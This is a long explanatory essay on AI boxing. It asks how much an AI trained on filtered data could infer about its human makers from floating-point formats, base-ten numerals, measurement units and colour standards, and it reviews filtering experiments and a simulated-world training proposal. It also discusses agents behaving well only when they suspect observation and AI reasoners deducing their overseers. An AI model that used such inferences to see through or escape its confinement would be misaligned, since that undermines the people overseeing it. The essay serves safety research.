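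Data that passes the rule must still reach the system as computer numbers, and commenters on davidad's post argued that computer arithmetic has local features of its own. Most computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each has a sign, a string of digits called the significand, and an exponent that scales the significand by a power of two. *Floating-point representations*, a set of physics course notes from the University of Mississippi, explains that this lets a fixed number of bits cover many orders of magnitude. The usual rules come from IEEE 754, a 1985 engineering standard. Its 64-bit format has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand.

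A program can detect some of these choices from its own calculations, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If only three significant digits are kept, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. One commenter imagined a computer that sums a list by splitting it equally among eight processor cores. The rounding errors would reveal that arrangement, and with enough such clues an AI might guess what kind of processor it was running on.

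davidad replied that binary floating point is natural almost anywhere. Binary and ternary are the simplest ways to represent information, he argued, and an exponent is the obvious way to extend the range. He would worry more if computers still used ten-digit decimal words, as the ENIAC of the 1940s did. That all human manufacturers moved to binary words with a power-of-two length is, to him, some evidence that other makers would do the same. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because those manufacturers copied one another and sold to the same customers.

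His critics answered by counting the decisions that remained. Somebody chose a 64-bit word and divided it between exponent and significand. Somebody also chose to include infinities, a "not a number" code for results such as 0/0, a negative zero separate from ordinary zero, and subnormals, extra values that fill the gap between zero and the smallest regular number. One commenter estimated that each choice carried a few bits of information, with a single bit for negative zero, and pointed out that these add up.

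Subnormals are well motivated, according to davidad, who expects at least 10 per cent of alien computers to have them. If the figure were exactly 10 per cent, and human computers were certain to have them, finding subnormals would favour human makers over aliens by ten to one, or about 3.3 bits. A feature can therefore make good engineering sense and still be evidence of who made it, if most other engineers would have left it out.

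| Feature | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | Universal | Two states are the easiest to tell apart in a circuit |
| A separate exponent | Universal | Any science deals with both very large and very small quantities |
| Subnormals | Uncertain | They solve a real problem, but Digital's VAX computers of the 1970s and 1980s lacked them |
| Negative zero | Local | It is useful in a few calculations, and the VAX lacked it too |
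| A 64-bit word with an 11-bit exponent | Local | Other human machines divided the bits differently |
| Spare bits inside "not a number" codes | Local | Their behaviour varies between manufacturers |

*Notes on numbers in computers*, a programmer's online notebook, lists formats of 36, 48, 60 and 80 bits besides the familiar 32 and 64. This supports treating the exact width as a local choice. davidad himself would filter out the spare bits in the last row.

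Most of these features point to a tradition of computer design, and it is hard to see what an 11-bit exponent could reveal about anyone's body. The word length is slightly more closely connected to the body. A 64-bit word is eight bytes, and IBM chose the eight-bit byte in the 1960s partly because it could hold either one letter or two decimal digits. But a reasoner would need to know that history to use the clue. The decimal constants that programmers leave in binary files are a much clearer mark.

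### The cost to usefulness

Go and tumbling blocks are very different from the work people want AI systems to do. In December 2022, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post that builds on davidad's argument, claimed that developers could confine an AI in this way with no loss of performance. davidad himself had claimed only that running a large training job deterministically would barely slow it down, and he called the restriction on data a real trade-off.

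A commenter on the later post objected that useful engineering depends on the facts the rule excludes. The chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and so would the clothing industry if people lived underwater. To design a faster processor, an AI would need to know in detail how present-day chip factories work, what tools are available and how compilers behave, and it would need an English description of what the customer wants. A more capable system might also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thought that at best a few very narrow slices of this work would be the same in a universe with different physics. The post's author granted that this might be a big concern but still thought it worth testing how much a confined system could do.

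That reply gives up the claim of no penalty and leaves the size of the penalty open. It may vary a good deal between tasks. Take a beam fixed at one end with a load at the other. The free end sinks by

δ = FL³ / (3EI),

where F is the load, L the length of the beam, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. A system could learn to choose good cross-sections for any values of F and E, and octopuses with elastic materials would find the same formula. Engineers could then supply the stiffness of steel, about 200 gigapascals, after the system had finished its work. If the beam is part of a footbridge, they would also supply the weight of a crowd. For a beam this division of labour is easy. For a drug or a chip factory, the local facts are most of the problem.

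A looser rule would also be enough for developers who want to hide only the makers. davidad's version changes both the makers and the laws of physics, but octopuses in our own universe would measure the same stiffness for steel. Developers could allow such constants and exclude only what depends on people. A proposal like STEM AI could then keep much of physics and some of chemistry, but Bostrom's peptide data would still contain traces of medical interest.

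### Simulated training worlds

Another proposal from 2022, Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, suggests raising AI agents inside simulated worlds, or "simboxes", to test whether they become altruistic before anyone releases them. ("LOVE" is short for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) The agents spend their whole lives in a low-technology setting, perhaps a historical one or a fantasy where magic replaces engineering. Solving a magic system's puzzles would show how inventive an agent is without teaching it real technology. Observers can watch, but their judgements never enter the simulation.

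Cannell wants the agents not to know they are being tested, since an agent that suspects it is being watched has a reason to behave well. His agents would lack even the words for computation and simulation. He worries less about escape than about religion, because an agent that expects a god to judge it after death would also have a selfish reason to act kindly. World designers would therefore have to write belief systems without such judgement.

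These worlds would break davidad's rule almost immediately. Human writers would design them with help from language models, and human players might enter them to guide the first agents. The agents would have roughly human bodies and would learn to predict the feelings and plans of those around them, so they would build the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to leave out. An agent raised there could know a lot about hands, grief and gossip without suspecting that anyone outside its world had them. If it came to believe that it had makers, it would already have a detailed hypothesis about what they were like.

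Cannell's scheme loses less usefulness than davidad's, because the agents learn to cooperate and invent in a rich environment. He also thinks it would require little extra training. Developers who would need N training runs to find a good design could do them all inside simulations, then train the chosen design once more on real data. With 20 exploratory runs, the extra run would add 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that simulated worlds take little compute to run and that a design which is altruistic in a simulated fantasy world stays altruistic after training on the internet. Developers would also have to keep modern knowledge out of worlds that language models help to write. The same problem arises when people try to train models only on text from before a certain date.

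### What data filtering has achieved

Data filtering, in which developers remove unwanted material from ordinary text before training, is the only one of these approaches that has been tested in large experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents and searched the training data for texts containing at least two of them. Their stronger filter removed every such text, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the flagged texts and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

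They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The standard four-choice test could overstate what the models knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, where chance would give 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version the filtered models scored at about the level of chance, with no visible loss of general ability. The filtering held up against 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood.

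However, the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, notes the same limit for models with search tools, which can look up what their training left out. Filtering removes stored knowledge but not the ability to use new knowledge. A domain-restricted reasoner that knew nothing about human hearing could likewise learn about it from the first manual it reads.

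Later work filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge, which makes theirs the closest experiment to hiding human anatomy. They marked tokens as medical, then either excluded them from what the model learned to predict or replaced them with a blank marker. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured success by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing used for the largest model with blanked tokens, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed.

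The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were also correct much less often. One model produced the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The paper reports the drop in correct answers as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

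Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still distinguish medical words from others almost as well as an unfiltered model, and that the difference shrank as the models grew. They attribute this to a model's ability to separate words it has practised predicting from words it hasn't. The removed words are therefore recognisable as a group, though the finding doesn't show that the model knows what medicine is. They also note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. A filter that misses a few phrases may therefore let a model learn more about a subject than the number of phrases suggests.

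All these filters look for topics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a developer's routine practice, lists personal data and sexual content among the material the developer's filters removed. None of the three projects set out to remove conventions, and their methods would not do so by accident. A search for pathogen names ignores the decimal numerals in the same article, the seven-day week in its timetable and the page numbers. The models that failed the medical examinations had still trained on billions of words that people wrote for other people.

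Conventions are also too common to filter in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues could remove a twelfth of their documents and still have enough to train on, but a filter that discarded every text containing a decimal numeral would leave very little. Developers would have to rewrite the numerals in another base instead. But a chemist who heated a sample to 200 degrees for 30 minutes chose those quantities partly because they are round in base ten, and rewriting the numerals wouldn't change the quantities.

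## Base ten and other number conventions

A base lets people write any whole number as a sum of the base's powers, each multiplied by a digit, as *What is the point of a base system?* explains. In base ten, the chemist's 200 degrees means two hundreds, no tens and no units. The same temperature would be written as 148 in base twelve (one 144, four twelves and eight units) and 310 in base eight. Any whole number above one can serve as a base, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer ten. The usual explanation for choosing it is that people have ten fingers. If that is correct, the way almost every number in a scientific corpus is written reflects human anatomy.

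### Ten among the world's languages

The linguist Bernard Comrie classified the number words of 196 languages in *Numeral Bases*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. He counted a language as having base n if it builds its number words by multiplying n by one number and adding another.

| System | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base ten | 125 | Mandarin: 26 is "two-ten-six" |
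| Base twenty | 20 | Diola-Fogny (Senegal): 51 is two twenties and eleven |
| Twenty below 100, ten above | 22 | Basque: 256 is two hundreds, two twenties and sixteen |
| Another base | 5 | Ekari (Indonesian Papua): 71 is "one and ten and sixty" |
| Points along the body | 4 | Kobon (New Guinea): the word for "shoulder" can mean 10 |
| Few numerals, no base | 20 | Mangarrayi (Australia): numerals stop at 3 |

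Ten is the base in 64 per cent of the sample and in 73 per cent of the 172 languages that have a base. Together with the two groups that use twenty, these decimal languages make up 97 per cent of the 172. Verkerk, Castillo Atehortua and Rzymski (2025), in *A phylogenetic analysis of numeral anchor choice*, cite a larger database in which 1,234 of 2,189 languages (56 per cent) are decimal.

However, these languages are not independent cases. Verkerk and colleagues point out that linguists can reconstruct a decimal system for the ancestors of the Austronesian, Bantu, Indo-European and Uralic languages, whose descendants inherited it. Speakers of other languages adopted it from conquerors and traders. People in Mesoamerica mostly counted in twenties before the Spanish conquest. Many of the region's languages then borrowed the Spanish word for 100, according to Comrie, and some speakers now use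 Spanish for all but the lowest numbers. Farris (1990) recounts in *Vigesimal Systems Found in California Indian Languages* that Spanish friars in California discouraged nondecimal counting. The 125 decimal languages may therefore owe their systems to far fewer separate inventions.

### Hands in the number words

Number words are more direct evidence that base ten came from fingers. *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages* (2025) traces the most common bases, five, ten and twenty, to the fingers of one hand, the fingers of both hands, and all the fingers and toes. Access Genealogy's *Indian Counting* reports that most North American words for five refer to a hand or a fist, and that at Point Barrow in Alaska six was "to the other hand 1". Farris translates the word for fifteen in Luiseño, a language of southern California, as "all my hand(s)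 and one my-foot". Several languages further north had a word for twenty that meant "one person".

Ten fingers evidently make base ten easy to invent, but many people with ten fingers never organised their counting around it. Dudojć, Bender and Anceschi (2025), in *Handy numerals*, examined 480 recorded systems for counting on the body and found that 80 per cent had no number that served as a building block for larger ones. Of the 90 with a main building block, 46 used ten, 25 used five and 7 used twenty, while the rest used 2, 4, 12 or 22. Kobon speakers, for example, count from the little finger of the left hand up the arm to the hole above the breastbone, which is 12, and then down the other side to 23. Ten falls on the shoulder and has no special role.

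Pelland, Greenhill and colleagues (2025), in *A solid base for scaling up*, complain that scholars rarely scrutinise claims about where number bases come from and don't agree on what a base is. Some call a number a base only if the system also marks its powers, as English marks the square of ten with "hundred". Comrie doesn't require this, so he counts Chukchi, a Siberian language, as having base twenty even though it has no separate word for 400.

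### Twenty, eight, six and sixty

Base twenty fits the theory that people count on their bodies, in this case on their fingers and toes. Farris quotes the historian of mathematics Karl Menninger, who observed that Arctic peoples readily counted in "men" of twenty although they could hardly go without shoes. Not every word for twenty refers to the body. Several Pomo languages of northern California called it a "stick", after the sticks people laid out to keep count.

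The Yuki of Round Valley, in the same region, counted in eights. Paleoglot (2011) quotes the anthropologist Victor Golla, who traces counting by fours and eights in California to an old practice of holding counting sticks between the fingers. A hand has four gaps, and Toucan Valley Publications describes the Yuki putting two twigs in each to make eight. According to Farris, the Coast Yuki and the Wappo counted in tens and the Huchnom in twenties. Although these four neighbouring peoples spoke related languages and had the same hands, they used three different bases.

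Base six is even rarer. The Surrey Morphology Group knew of it only in southern New Guinea (*How to count to 1296 in Ngkolmpu*, 2018). Evans (2009), in *Two pus one makes thirteen*, describes Nen, a language with about 300 speakers and single words for 6, 36, 216, 1,296 and 7,776. Its speakers use the higher words only for yams. In the 1930s, an anthropologist watched a ceremonial count among the nearby Keraakie in which two men set down three yams each at a time, making six. Local yams also fit together in a ring of six, like petals.

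Nen speakers count six on the hand by touching five fingers and then the wrist. Evans doubts that this alone would produce base six, because everybody has wrists and hardly anybody counts in sixes. The base probably comes from stacking vegetables. Nen also has an expression for ten that comes from a pair of hands, "side of hand and side of hand", which one speaker used when telling Evans about ten children.

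The Sumerians used base sixty, and Babylonian scribes later developed it into a written place-value system. Within each place they used separate signs for ten and one, writing 47 as four tens and seven ones. A reader who saw complete numerals could therefore tell that the system grouped by ten within each sixty. Comrie notes that every language in his survey with a base of twenty or more also builds its lower numbers from smaller units. Roman numerals, which survive in chemical names such as iron(III) and manganese(VII), have signs for 5, 50 and 500 as well as for 10, 100 and 1,000. These signs could suggest to a reader that their makers grouped ten as two fives.

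### The missing comparison

To judge how strongly base ten points to ten fingers, a reasoner needs a likelihood ratio. If the rival hypothesis is that the makers had eight fingers, the ratio is

P(base ten | ten fingers) / P(base ten | eight fingers).

Surveys of languages give a rough value for the top of this fraction, the chance that ten-fingered counters choose base ten. Ignoring the problem of inheritance, we can take it as 73 per cent, the share of languages with a base that use ten. The surveys can't give the bottom, the chance that eight-fingered counters choose base ten, because every counter in the sample had ten fingers. Adding another thousand human languages would only make the top more precise. If eight-fingered counters chose base ten 1 per cent of the time, finding it would favour ten fingers by 73 to 1, or about 6 bits. If they chose it 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because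 ten is a convenient size, the ratio would be about 2.4 to 1, or little more than one bit.

If ten were an especially efficient base for any counter, the bottom figure would be high. *How communicatively optimal are exact numeral systems?* (2026) finds that not all languages efficiently balance having few number words to learn with having short expressions, contrary to what some linguists have argued, and calls for more attention to accidents of history. It is also hard to see why a designer without fingers would prefer ten to twelve, since twelve divides evenly by 2, 3, 4 and 6, while ten divides evenly only by 2 and 5.

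The exceptions also provide indirect evidence. *Finger-Counting and Numerical Structure* (Overmann, 2021) links some of the variation between number systems to how people use their hands to count. The Yuki arrived at eight by counting the gaps between their fingers, and other peoples arrived at twenty by counting toes as well as fingers. This suggests that the base depends on how many things people have available to count on, and that eight-fingered people counting on their fingers would usually arrive at eight. But the yams show that those things needn't be part of the body. A reader who knew nothing about hands could reasonably conclude from base ten that its makers once counted with ten of something.

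### A factor of five in a binary file

Data can contain evidence that its author used base ten even where no decimal digit appears. In 2022 an online decoding contest gave entrants a file of 2,095 64-bit floating-point numbers. A program had calculated all of them from the first three, the seeds 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, so almost all the evidence about the author's number base is in those three.

Programmers often write binary data in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four bits and the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15. In this notation, the file stores 1.3 as

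3FF4CCCCCCCCCCCD.

The first three characters give the sign and the exponent, and here they mean a positive number that needs no scaling. The other thirteen give a fraction to add to 1. The 4 contributes 4/16, or 1/4. After it comes a run of Cs, each of which is 12, or 1100 in binary. If 1100 repeated forever from the start of the fraction, its value would be

12/16 + 12/16² + 12/16³ + … = (12/16) / (1 − 1/16) = 12/15 = 4/5.

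In this number the run starts one character later, so it contributes a sixteenth of 4/5, which is 1/20. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/20 = 13/10, or 1.3. The D at the end is a C that the computer rounded up when it ran out of space.

The repeated C's show a factor of five in the denominator. A fraction whose denominator is a power of two terminates in binary, as one half does. A four-bit block that repeats forever equals some number of fifteenths, and a repeating C is 12/15, which reduces to 4/5. Binary hardware gives no reason to divide by five, and the repetition is unlikely to be luck, since ten more random hexadecimal characters would all match the first C about once in a trillion tries.

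A five in the denominator is consistent with base ten, but also with bases five, twenty and sixty. The author can't have written the seeds as short fractions in base five, because the denominator of 13/10 also has a factor of two, so its expansion never ends in that base. Base twenty is harder to exclude, because the seeds need only one place after the point in both base ten (13/10, 21/10 and −5/10) and base twenty (26/20, 42/20 and −10/20).

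Suppose the author picked each seed at random from the one-place fractions in some range. An author using base ten would always produce tenths. An author using base twenty would have twice as many fractions to choose from, and half of them, those with even numerators, would be tenths. The chance that all three seeds would be tenths is then (1/2)³ = 1/8. The data therefore favour ten over twenty by 8 to 1, or three bits, and a reasoner that began with no preference would end up 89 per cent sure of ten. Against base sixty, where one fraction in six is a tenth, the ratio is 6³ = 216 to 1, or nearly eight bits.

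The weakest step is the assumption that the numbers were chosen at random. One half is a natural choice in any even base, so counting one bit of evidence from −0.5 may be unjustified. Without that bit, the evidence for base ten over base twenty falls to two bits.

### Round numbers in scientific data

Ordinary scientific data contain evidence of base ten. People who read a dial or estimate a quantity tend to favour certain final digits, usually 0 and 5, a habit statisticians call digit preference. Traditional blood-pressure gauges have a mark every two millimetres of mercury, so about a fifth of readings should end in zero, but doctors and nurses record zeros far more often. Demographers see the same habit in census ages and measure it with Whipple's index. They count the people aged 23 to 62 who gave an age ending in 0 or 5, divide by a fifth of everyone in that range, and multiply by 100.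 A population with no preference scores about 100, and one where everybody gave such an age would score 500.

Even a mild preference adds up. Suppose 30 per cent of the blood-pressure readings in a dataset end in zero, where observers with no preference would produce 20 per cent. The average evidence from each reading is

0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.04 bits,

so a thousand independent readings supply about 40 bits. That is overwhelming evidence that the observers liked multiples of ten. It isn't 40 bits of evidence about their fingers, though, because fingers affected the readings only through the number base. By the data-processing inequality, no quantity of readings can reveal more about fingers than the base itself does.

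The metric prefixes are a more deliberate use of ten. Kilo, mega and giga are successive powers of 1,000, or 10³, while makers who wrote in base eight might have preferred 512 or 4,096. Some physical constants also have values rounded in base ten. Since 2019 the International System of Units has set the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The digits stop there because a committee rounded the measured value and made the result the definition, not because physics requires it.

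Preferred numbers, which manufacturers use to decide which sizes of a product to make, leave a mark that is harder to erase. In the 1870s the French army engineer Charles Renard proposed spacing sizes by a constant ratio, with five steps to each factor of ten. A common series for resistors, the components that limit current in a circuit, has twelve:

10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27, 33, 39, 47, 56, 68, 82.

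The next value is 100, and the pattern starts again. Each value is ideally 10^(1/12), or about 1.21, times the one before, so parts with a 10 per cent tolerance cover almost the whole range with little overlap. Makers who used base eight could have had nearly the same spacing with eleven steps per factor of eight.

A library of circuits will contain many resistors of 4.7, 47 and 470 ohms. Each value is ten times the one before, so a reader could find the factor of ten even if somebody had replaced the ohm and rewritten every number in base eight. The standard series also has 27 and 33 where equal ratios would give about 26 and 32. No formula explains these differences, which reflect a decision by the people who drew up the list, and it is hard to see how their anatomy could have affected it.

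### Recovering a hidden unit

Rounding can reveal a unit as well as a base. If people cut timber to whole numbers of feet, for example, the lengths will cluster around multiples of a foot even in a table that gives them in metres. In 1974 the statistician David Kendall, in *Hunting quanta*, developed a way to find such a unit without knowing its size beforehand. Archaeologists call it the cosine quantogram, and it gives each candidate unit q a score:

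φ(q) = √(2/N) × Σ cos(2πxᵢ/q)

Here N is the number of measurements, xᵢ is each measurement, and Σ means that we add up the cosines. The cosine is 1 for a measurement that is a whole multiple of q and −1 for one halfway between two multiples. If q is unrelated to the data, the cosines mostly cancel. The factor √(2/N) keeps chance scores at a typical size of about 1, however many measurements there are.

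For five invented weights of 19.6, 30.1, 40.3, 49.8 and 70.2 grams, a unit of 10 grams scores 3.1, close to the maximum of √10 (about 3.2), while a unit of 7 grams scores only 1.1. A unit of 5 grams scores 3.0, because every multiple of ten is also a multiple of five. As with bases ten and twenty, the reader has to notice that the smaller unit would also allow weights near 25 or 35 grams, and that the set contains none.

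A search through thousands of candidate units will nearly always find one that scores well by chance. Kendall therefore ran the method on simulated data, with and without a built-in unit. A high score deserves attention only if data without a unit rarely score as high.

The method has worked well on Bronze Age trade. Merchants left thousands of balance weights across Europe, Anatolia and Mesopotamia. Archaeology's *Bronze Age Merchants Developed Measurement System* (2021) reports that more than 2,000 of them share a unit of less than half an ounce (14 grams), with a deviation of about 5 per cent. To see how this variation could arise, the researchers carved 100 stone weights, copying each from a randomly chosen earlier one. Ialongo, Hermann and Rahmstorf (2021) found in *Bronze age weight systems as a measure of market integration* that the copying errors matched those in the ancient weights.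 In their simulation, a single original unit that spread and drifted in this way produced the observed distribution of units, with little involvement from political authorities.

Ialongo and a colleague, Lago, also studied broken bronze. According to Moneyness (2021), a blog on the history of money, they weighed 1,411 fragments from Italy, Poland and Germany and used the quantogram to compare them with the balance weights. People seem to have broken the metal into pieces that matched the weight system, perhaps to use as money. The archaeologists found this pattern from measurements alone, without a written account of the system. They learned about trade from it, but little about anyone's body can be inferred from a unit of a few grams.

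The megalithic yard is more doubtful. Alexander Thom, a Scottish engineer who surveyed Britain's prehistoric stone circles, believed that their builders shared a precise unit of about 0.83 metres. He conceded in *Megaliths and Mathematics* (1966) that almost any random set of diameters will yield an apparent unit, and that he had no independent value to test. Kendall examined a unit of 1.66 metres, twice Thom's yard. Thom had fitted egg shapes and other curves to some sites, which could bias the result towards his unit, so Kendall used only the diameters of true circles. This left a smaller sample, and Kendall thought a decisive test had to wait until researchers agreed on which data to use.

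The dispute affects what the stones can reveal about their builders. A precise unit would mean that communities across Britain copied the same measuring rod, while a loose unit of around 1.66 metres could come from people pacing out the circles, since two walking steps cover roughly that distance. In that case, the unit would reflect the length of their legs.

Sometimes no unit appears. In *Early evidence for capacity standardisation in Western Europe*, archaeologists applied the quantogram to the capacities of 428 ancient vessels from Mailhac in southern France and found no clear peak. The potters may have had no unit, several units, or one that they used for only some of their pots, and a flat quantogram can't distinguish between these possibilities.

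### Sixty, twenty-four and two

A reader who had only the number could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its makers' hands. Sixty, which survives in minutes, seconds and degrees, is the smallest number that divides evenly by every number from 1 to 6. That might be useful for sharing goods or dividing time, whatever kind of hands the makers had. According to a popular theory, though, sixty came from people counting twelve finger joints with the thumb of one hand and keeping track of the twelves on the five fingers of the other. Dudojć and colleagues list two body-based systems built on twelve and place that value in the Middle East, but recent habits there can't establish what Sumerians did five thousand years ago.

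Twenty-four is not a multiple of five. The day has 24 hours because the Egyptians divided daylight and night into twelve parts each. A reader that assumed every popular number was a count of fingers might infer from 24 that humans have four hands with six fingers each, and could not discover the mistake from the number alone.

Binary is the most misleading of the three, because the 2, 8, 16, 32 and 64 that fill computer data could suggest makers with eight or sixteen fingers. The better explanation, from davidad, is that binary is natural for almost any makers of computers. A reader with circuit diagrams could work that out and set the powers of two aside. The fives in the same data would then stand out, because the circuits don't explain them.

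### Taking the tens out

Rewriting every numeral in binary or hexadecimal would take little computing, but numbers such as 1.3 would lose their exact short form. It would also hide little, because the puzzle file was in binary from the start and its first number still revealed a factor of five.

To go further, developers would have to change the quantities. Suppose the furnace temperatures in a chemistry dataset are all multiples of ten degrees. Adding a random amount between −5 and 5 to each would spread the remainders evenly and reduce the quantogram's expected score at ten to zero. It would also introduce a typical error of 10/√12, or about 2.9 degrees, into temperatures that the chemists may have controlled much more precisely. If a reaction doubles in speed with every ten degrees, an increase of 2.9 degrees speeds it up by about 22 per cent. The method suits counts even less, because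 it could record an experiment on 50 mice as having used 48.3.

Developers could shift each resistor value in the training data at random by up to 10 per cent, which would blur the repeating series. A system trained on the altered data might design circuits with resistors that nobody sells. Engineers could then substitute the nearest standard part, with an error of up to about 10 per cent in the twelve-step series. A simple indicator light would work just as well with the substitute, but a filter meant to pick out a narrow band of frequencies might miss that band.

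## Colour encoding and image compression

Colour standards contain far more information about the human body than decimal notation, whose base of ten may come from our fingers. The designers of colour standards measured how people see and recorded the results in tables. Screens, cameras and image files still follow those tables, so a colour photograph needs only three numbers for each point.

### Why three numbers are enough

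Light usually contains many wavelengths, and its spectrum gives the power at each one. People see wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so measuring a spectrum every 10 nanometres across that range gives 31 numbers. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, explain how the eye reduces them to three. Daytime colour vision relies on three types of cone, called S, M and L because they are most sensitive to short, middle and long wavelengths. Every photon a cone absorbs has the same effect, whatever its wavelength, so the cone can't distinguish a dim light that it absorbs well from a bright light that it absorbs badly. People see colour only by comparing the responses of the three types.

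Write the spectrum as a column of numbers, b, and the sensitivities of the three cone types as the three rows of a matrix, R. The cone responses are then

r = Rb.

Two lights look identical if Rb₁ = Rb₂, or equivalently, R(b₁ − b₂) = 0. Physically different lights that satisfy this equation are called metamers. The difference between them produces no net response in any of the three cone types.

An invented eye that divides the spectrum into four bands shows how this works.

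| | Violet | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S cone sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M cone sensitivity | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| L cone sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Power of the flat light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Power of the uneven light | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

For the flat light, the cone responses are 3 + 3 = 6 for S, 3 + 9 + 6 = 18 for M and 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 for L. The uneven light gives 4 + 2 = 6, 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 and 2 + 8 + 2 = 12, so the two lights look the same. Their difference, (1, −1, 1, −1), produces no net response in any cone type. An animal with a fourth receptor that responded only to red could tell them apart, because that receptor would register 3 for the flat light and 2 for the uneven one.

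Colour screens depend on metamers, which are different light spectra that look the same colour to humans. To show a lemon, a screen mixes red, green and blue light so that human cones respond as they would to the lemon, without reproducing its spectrum. The match could fail completely for a creature with different receptors.

### Seventeen observers

The measurements behind modern colour standards come from two sets of experiments in and near London in the 1920s. Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data* reconstructs both. W. D. Wright, at Imperial College, showed ten people a small square about two degrees wide. A single wavelength lit one half, and a mixture of red, green and blue lights (650, 530 and 460 nanometres) lit the other. The observers adjusted the mixture until the halves matched.

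Most pure wavelengths are too vivid for any mixture of the three lights to match. In those cases the observer added one of the lights to the test side instead, and the experimenter recorded its amount as negative.

J. Guild, at the National Physical Laboratory, had carried out similar experiments with seven observers more than a year before Wright began. He used coloured filters instead of single wavelengths and took measurements at 36 points along the spectrum. He didn't publish until 1931, after he noticed that Wright's results agreed almost exactly with his own once both were expressed in terms of the same three lights. Multiplying by a 3 × 3 matrix is enough to convert results from one set of three lights to another, because colour matches add and scale almost perfectly.

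Guild averaged the two sets and filled the gaps to make a table in 5-nanometre steps. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) used the data to define its 1931 "standard observer", a hypothetical person with average colour vision. Most digital colour formats still define their red, green and blue relative to this observer, so the colours in an ordinary digital photograph depend on how seventeen people saw small patches of light about a century ago.

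The average does not show the differences between Wright's observers, who agreed closely about pure wavelengths but not about white. The share of red light they needed to match the laboratory's standard white ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, because people have different amounts of yellow pigment at the centre of the retina.

The standard also contains a known mistake. Wright and Guild had recorded the proportions of the three lights but not their absolute strengths. The CIE worked out the strengths by assuming that some weighted sum of the three matching curves equalled a brightness curve from 1924. According to Brainard and Stockman, that curve greatly underestimates the eye's sensitivity at short wavelengths. Later experimenters obtained better data, including matches from 49 people in 1959, and the CIE has since recommended new curves. But the 1931 version is still used because so many instruments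 and records are based on it. Someone who relied on it to learn about human vision would conclude that people see violet light worse than they do.

### What matching cannot settle

Even perfect matching data would not determine the cone sensitivities. In the four-band example, adding the M row to the L row gives a new receptor with sensitivities (1, 4, 4, 1). Its response is 30 to both the flat light (3 + 12 + 12 + 3) and the uneven one (4 + 8 + 16 + 2). A creature with this receptor in place of the L cone would accept exactly the same matches as one with the original cones.

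If the true sensitivities are R, then AR is an alternative set for any invertible 3 × 3 matrix A, and ARx = 0 exactly when Rx = 0. Eyes with either set would miss the same patterns, so no amount of matching data can distinguish them. Matches can identify the family of curves, but not the individual curves.

The matrix has nine unknown entries. Brainard and Stockman reduce them to eight because S cones hardly respond to long-wavelength red light, and to five if only the shapes of the curves matter, not their heights. Colour matches made by colour-blind people can supply the rest. Many of these people lack one cone type but have normal versions of the other two, which researchers can now confirm from their genes. They accept every match that people with normal colour vision accept, and some others.

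Suppose a person with the four-band eye has no M cones. The flat light (3, 3, 3, 3) and the light (4, 2, 3, 4) look the same to this person, because both produce a response of 6 in the S cones and 12 in the L cones. Someone with M cones would see a difference, since their M response falls from 18 to 16. If the third receptor were the rival (1, 4, 4, 1), its response would fall from 30 to 28, and the person without M cones would also see a difference. This one extra match therefore rules out the rival. By comparing people who lack different cones, researchers can recover the shape of each curve, but not its height.

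A reader could do the same with technical data only if the data recorded how people differ, but a standard observer averages those differences away.

### An eye or a sensor

A reader with unlabelled colour files can find that the numbers come in groups of three, but the three channels might reflect the design of a camera rather than three types of receptor. Real files with four channels can also mislead a reader, as the four numbers in Yudkowsky's story did. Some image formats add a fourth number for transparency, and printing files often have one channel for each of four inks.

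A commenter on *Challenge*, an online decoding puzzle, advised puzzle-makers against giving aliens exactly three types of receptor covering 400 to 700 nanometres, because both choices copy the human eye. Even on Earth, most mammals have two cone types, and the third type in humans comes from a gene duplication in a primate ancestor.

Scientific images suggest that pictures have three colour channels because of the screens that display them or the people who look at them, rather than the sensors that record them. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands of light, and a microscope that detects fluorescent dyes may record two, four or five. Researchers usually convert all of these to three channels when they publish a picture. If the number came from the sensors, it should vary with them.

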